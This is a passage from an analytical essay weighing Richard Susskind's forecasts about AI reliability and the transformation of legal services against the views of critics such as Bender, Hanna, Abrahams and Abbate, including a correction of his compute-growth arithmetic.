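| 48 appeals from those 1,000 answers | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

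With this reviewer, checking every answer does more harm than good once the machine's error rate falls below about 3%. A better reviewer would lower that threshold, and Sales's training is meant to produce one. A reviewer who approves everything neither corrects nor introduces errors, but still charges for the work.

The last row shows why the dispute is narrower than it seems. Sales also suggested that AI might make the first decision in fields such as planning or welfare, with a human court to review it. Suppose that eight of the ten people with a wrong decision appeal, along with 40 people whose decision was right. The same reviewer now reduces the number of wrong decisions from ten to six, including the two that nobody appealed, because errors are much more common among the appeals. So Susskind could be right that a human should not check every answer, and Sales could be right that courts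 need human experts above the machine. But the scheme depends on people noticing that a decision is wrong, which is hard if they aren't given reasons for it.

Experts take years to train, so firms and courts have to decide whether to train them before knowing if Susskind's forecast is correct. If he is right, the training will have wasted some money, but without it they may have nobody left who can tell that he is wrong.

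### Not-us thinking, and a book written without AI

Susskind suspects that many of these objections come from "not-us thinking". He and his son Daniel noticed it while studying eight professions for their 2015 book. Members of each profession saw far more scope for AI in the others than in their own. Legal Talk Network's *Perplexed about AI?* (2025) attributes this habit to most people, not only lawyers. On the American Arbitration Association's podcast, Susskind also attributed it to judges, who say they handle the hardest cases and need refined insight and experience.

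Eight professions cannot each be the one that AI affects least, so most of these people must be wrong, but they may be wrong about other jobs rather than their own. People know the awkward parts of their own job and see other jobs from the outside, so they may underestimate how hard those jobs are to automate. A self-serving belief can also be true. Lord Sales has an obvious interest in the survival of judges, but that doesn't affect whether junior lawyers learn by reading 50 cases.

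One of the podcast's hosts, Zach Abramowitz, asked Susskind whether he was guilty of the same thing. Susskind said that none of *How to Think About AI* was written by AI and that using it would have felt like "cheating as an author", though he admitted it would probably have improved the draft. He attributed his reluctance to his "romantic vision" and "irrational side", and accepted that it was very similar to the attitude he criticises in lawyers. In his defence, he argued that more is at stake in public dispute resolution. He said readers can take or leave a book, but society should use every possible tool to make justice better and cheaper.

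The distinction is fair, and it makes his position less hypocritical than it first sounds. But he also felt strongly that he should tell readers how he had written the book, which suggests he thought some of them would care. His book looks like an example of work in which the process has value in itself, though in 2018 he said he struggled to find examples of such work.

In the anniversary edition, Susskind allows that criminal law might be different from other legal work, but only because society may regard human involvement there as "intrinsically important". Sales likewise excludes serious criminal proceedings from his suggested experiments. If the exception rests on what society values, it is hard to see why it should apply only to criminal law. A mother who loses custody of her children may care just as much that a person heard her and made the decision. Susskind would presumably reply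 that attitudes change. When he asked whether we would accept outcomes from a system with no sense of justice, he said he was not sure that our children and grandchildren would answer as we might.

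## The claim that today's systems are the worst we will ever use

Our grandchildren may accept decisions from a machine, but presumably not ones based on invented cases. Many lawyers dismiss generative AI because it invents citations. Susskind answered them on the American Arbitration Association's podcast in June 2025, saying it was very clear to him that these systems will never be worse than they are now, and that they are likely to keep improving.

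He accuses people who dwell on such faults of technological myopia, which means judging a technology's long-term potential by the limits of its current version. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site on behavioural ethics, quotes the book's definition of it as a tendency "to pay excessive attention to the current version and its current limitations". Whether the attention is excessive depends on whether the faults can be fixed. Susskind treats invented citations as fixable, while Chomsky and colleagues call the defects of such programs "ineradicable".

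The accusation does not apply to complaints about using AI today. Susskind agrees that a lawyer who wants a productivity tool is right to ask how often it makes mistakes.

He has a separate name, irrational rejectionism, for dogmatically dismissing a system without having tried it. He says he is amazed how often people who speak badly of ChatGPT have never used it. *The Legal Profession Isn’t Ready for What's Coming* (2026), a report by the legal services company Axiom on a talk he gave to in-house lawyers, describes his remedy. He praised a general counsel who had everyone in the department use AI for at least half an hour a day for six months.

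This is a fair reply to people who have never used these systems, but a lawyer who caught ChatGPT inventing a case has used one. Trying a system is also a poor way to find rare errors. If one answer in 50 contains an invented case, a person who asks 20 questions has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none.

### Six hypotheses about where AI is going

Susskind says that *How to Think About AI* sets out six hypotheses about the future of AI, and Axiom names them all. The Critic's *Is the future bright?* (2025) lists five and then discusses a sixth separately.

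| Hypothesis | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hype | AI's limitations prevent widespread adoption, the bubble bursts and people return to their old ways of working |
| Generative AI Plus | Today's kind of system becomes fully reliable but goes no further |
| AGI | Systems match human performance on all cognitive tasks, though not by thinking as humans do |
| Superintelligence | Systems exceed human performance and develop the next generation themselves |
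| Singularity | Humans and machines merge |
| AI evolution, or replacement | Humanity creates intelligences greater than its own, which eventually supplant it |

On Axiom's podcast in April 2026, Susskind rejected the hype hypothesis and called the idea of a reliable plateau "wildly more plausible". He takes no formal position on whether AGI will arrive, but thinks leaders who fail to plan for it are guilty of a "dereliction of duty". He told the in-house lawyers that in 2022 leading developers expected AGI in 20 to 40 years, and that many now expect it in five to ten.

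Near the top, the list omits the possibility that AI keeps improving and millions of people find it useful, but it still needs checking. That possibility lies between the hype hypothesis, under which people give up AI, and Generative AI Plus, under which it becomes fully reliable. Gary Marcus's view that large language models are useful but will not deliver the promised revolution also falls somewhere between the two. Refuting the hype hypothesis therefore does not show that AI will become reliable.

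### Never getting worse

Taken literally, Susskind's claim means only that the best available system will not get worse. That is hard to dispute, because a developer whose new model disappoints can keep selling the old one. But it doesn't imply that systems will improve soon or by much. The claim was just as true of *Latent Damage Law* in 1988, and anyone waiting then for a far more powerful system for legal work had to wait 34 years for ChatGPT, which works on different principles. Susskind himself recounts the "AI winters" in which progress stagnated, as Botsford notes in *Book review*.

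Even the modest claim can fail for a particular user. A company may withdraw the model that a law firm relies on. Parliament may shorten a limitation period, and a model trained on the old one will start giving wrong answers unless somebody updates it.

### Getting much better

Susskind clearly means more than this. On the podcast he argued that, given the "massive investment" in AI, there is minimal chance that the market will fail to overcome many of today's problems. He also points to the pace of breakthroughs. *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It* (Marr, 2025) quotes him as saying that breakthroughs used to come every five to ten years and now come every six to twelve months, though he counts new uses and ideas as well as technical advances.

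Investment shows what investors expect, and a believer in the hype hypothesis would call the same spending a bubble. Susskind's growth figures also need correcting. He told Marr that the computing power available for training doubles every six months, and that 20 doublings in a decade would mean a billion-fold increase. Twenty doublings give about a million-fold increase (2²⁰). A billion-fold increase would take 30 doublings, or 15 years at that rate.

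In the 2023 notes that Aldridge reprinted, he cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil as claiming that the performance of neural networks doubles every 3.5 months, a 300,000-fold increase in six years. Doubling at that rate would give an increase of about 1.6-million-fold. The figures closely resemble those OpenAI published in 2018 for the computing power used in the largest training runs, which is an input to training rather than a measure of performance.

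Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong, and its successors have a million times the computing power, which is six tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase halves the error rate, it falls to about 0.16%. If each cuts it by only a tenth, it stays above 5%. Both rates of improvement are invented, and we can't tell from the growth in computing power alone which is closer to the truth.

The systems' capabilities are better evidence, and they favour Susskind. Gibb (2025), in *Controlling AI is the great challenge of our age*, recounts some of the book's milestones. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world-class player of the board game Go, four games to one. Each machine played a single game. ChatGPT, which followed six years later, could answer almost any question in ordinary language. By June 2026, according to Axiom, Susskind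 could cite a statement by Anthropic that AI had written nearly all the code in recent versions of its chatbot Claude.

This record is hard to reconcile with a technology that has hit a roadblock, or with Marcus's "point of diminishing returns".

The public may not get the full benefit, though. A developer can keep its strongest model for its own staff, so AI could get much better while the version on a high-street solicitor's computer improves slowly.

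### Reliable without supervision

Susskind's most ambitious forecast is about reliability, and he has softened it slightly. In June 2025 he thought generative AI would be "entirely reliable" by 2030. By September 2026, Rose reported, he expected it to be "reliable for most practical purposes" by the early 2030s, and most systems to need no human supervision. He does not say in either forecast what error rate would count as reliable.

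AI's progress in writing software gives this forecast only limited support. A programmer can run code to see whether it works. Axiom's chief technology officer, CJ Saretto, said on the company's podcast that because AI writes in minutes what would take a person days, engineers have time to get it wrong five times. No program can check in the same way whether a letter to a landlord states the law correctly, and a tenant who sends a wrong one may not get another try.

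Somebody would also have to show that a system had become reliable. To be 95% confident that it makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 answers, testers would need a competent person to check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no serious mistakes.

Susskind expects new techniques to augment or replace today's methods. Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* summarises his view that technologies nobody has yet invented will affect us far more in the 2030s than the tools we have now. A permanent flaw in large language models would therefore not refute his forecast, but the forecast is also harder to support, because the progress of these models is weak evidence about techniques that do not exist. Marcus, who wants a different kind of machine, could agree with much of it.

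### Susskind's forecasts and what happened

Since 2023 Susskind has made separate forecasts about AI systems and about legal services.

| Date | AI systems | Legal services | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Increasingly capable and accurate; in the long run, better than humans at many if not most activities | No transformation within two years, but one "in the late 2020s and beyond" | Aldridge |
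| June 2025 | Entirely reliable by 2030 | Mostly efficiency gains for two or three years; disruption in the 2030s | American Arbitration Association |
| April 2026 | Possibly near AGI in the 2030s | No transformation in two or three years, but one in the 2030s | Axiom's podcast |
| September 2026 | Reliable for most practical purposes by the early 2030s | In the long run, limited scope for traditional lawyering | Rose |

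Only the two-year deadline from 2023 has passed, and Susskind was right that AI would not transform legal services by then. His current forecast of a quiet few years is more open to dispute. Harvard Law School's research programme *AI & the Legal Profession* says AI is already "restructuring" the profession.

Meanwhile, Susskind has moved his date for the transformation from the late 2020s into the 2030s. Before ChatGPT, he had expected it even sooner. In Legal Cheek's *AI and online courts will flourish and replace ‘old ways of working’* (2019), he said that AI and online courts would come to life in the 2020s and replace the way lawyers worked.

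Susskind has been better at predicting what technology would make possible than how soon lawyers would change, which he expected to happen faster than it did. Michael Cross, news editor of the Law Society Gazette, recalls that in 1998 Susskind expected the internet to become the natural first place to look for information within 15 years. Only 39% of solicitors had internet access at the time. In 2016, according to the Law Society Gazette, he said lawyers had until the early 2020s to prepare for massive technological advances, and that systems would be able to diagnose clients' legal problems and respond to them. ChatGPT still came sooner than he had expected.

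### The advance of a technology and its adoption

Susskind explains this pattern by distinguishing the advance of a technology, which he thinks follows an exponential curve, from its adoption, which he calls "a far more jagged affair". Regulation, culture or a lack of economic incentives can keep people from using something that already works. On Axiom's podcast, Saretto gave the example of airport security. He said software had for over a decade been better than people at finding knives and guns in scanned bags, yet staff still watch the screens.

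In 2025 Susskind used the distinction against newcomers to the field who predicted that the legal profession had 18 months left. *Legal work could be fully automated within 18 months* (Robbie, 2026) reported a very similar forecast by Suleyman the following February. The distinction is sound, but it could excuse almost any failed forecast. If lawyers are as busy as ever in 2040, Susskind could say that the technology advanced and the profession did not adopt it. That excuse would not cover his forecast about reliability, so that forecast is the better test of his argument.

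Nick Abrahams, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, used the distinction to argue against Susskind in the Law Society Gazette. Susskind had written in The Times in March 2025 that there would be "little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035" if the leaders of most AI companies were right about the speed of progress. Abrahams replied that there were more lawyers than ever, nearly 17 years after Susskind published *The End of Lawyers?* in 2008. He also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton had predicted in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States has grown by 1.4% a year since then.

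It is a little unfair to judge the 2008 book by the number of lawyers. Cross points out that Susskind has always stressed the question mark in the title, and that AI plays only a small part in the book. The number also cannot refute a conditional forecast for 2035.

Abrahams has a better argument about demand. When something becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. He gives the example of a US Treasury rule on cryptocurrency, for which officials expected about 200 public submissions. Campaigners built an AI app for writing them, more than 120,000 arrived, and somebody had to review them all. But this kind of extra work keeps lawyers busy only if machines can write complaints but not answer them. Abrahams also says that customers of Lawpath, the online legal service he co-founded, showed little interest in doing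 without a human lawyer. That is some evidence for his side, though he has a commercial interest because Lawpath sells online services combined with human lawyers.

### Why the sceptics distrust the promise

An Ethics Unwrapped essay contrasts Susskind's view with two books, *The AI Con* (2025) by Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, and *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to the essay, these critics may be correct now but wrong later if Susskind is right about technological myopia.

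Bender and Hanna point out that people have promised future benefits from AI before. They quote Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, responding to a 2018 call to slow research down and consult the people it might affect. Etzioni said he was in a rush because people were dying in cars and hospitals and going without proper legal representation. Bender and Hanna reply that there has since been no miraculous improvement in road safety, health or the treatment of migrants. They also think companies use such promises to escape regulation. Susskind argues much as Etzioni did when he says that an AI-based service would be far better than the nothing many people have now, although he adds that not everything is better than nothing. Bender and Hanna's reply does not show that the benefits will never come, but it does show why a promise without a date should not excuse harm that a system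 does today.

Bender also denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, a court cannot tell from the claim that "AI is improving" whether a particular product has improved. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related mistake, the halo effect, in which people judge a technology by a few impressive examples. A buyer who hears that a machine beat a chess champion may assume that another machine will do the job they need. Lawyers would make the same mistake if they trusted a chatbot with their citations because AI is good at writing software.

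The sceptics still need to explain what the systems can do. The economist Brad DeLong attended a launch event for *The AI Con*. In *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* (2025), he agrees that the boom is "ludicrous and delusional", but complains that he heard a lot about what AI is not and very little about what it is. That omission looks worse now that software engineers use AI to write their code.

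### Whether Susskind is uncritical

Janet Abbate, who faults Susskind's book for neglecting process, also calls it "full of contradictions" in her 2026 review for *Metascience*. She says he both distrusts and admires the tech industry, and that he knows AI's shortcomings but is "uncritical of its promise". In her view, he also "leaves little room for human agency" and never asks readers to imagine AI controlled by anyone but "giant, unaccountable corporations". Susskind's argument from investment is open to this criticism, since he expects the market to deliver better systems whatever the rest of us do.

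Botsford quotes Susskind as "increasingly concerned and sometimes even scared" about the dangers of AI. Gibb reports that Susskind calls dismissing talk of existential risk "either disingenuous or plain daft", though he thinks such disasters unlikely. He told the in-house lawyers that the closest comparison to AI is nuclear technology.

Susskind's fear that AI may one day replace humanity shows that he is no cheerleader, but it does not answer Abbate. To fear this, he must already accept that AI will become enormously capable, so the fear doesn't show that he has examined that promise critically. He does better on corporate power. He told Marr that it was a "fundamental risk" for so few companies to hold the data, chips and processing power, and asked how society should redistribute the wealth that AI creates. But he was asking what to do with the proceeds, while Abbate wants readers to consider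 who designs the systems and for what purpose. If the leading developers keep their strongest models to themselves, a few companies will have chosen which systems the rest of us can use.
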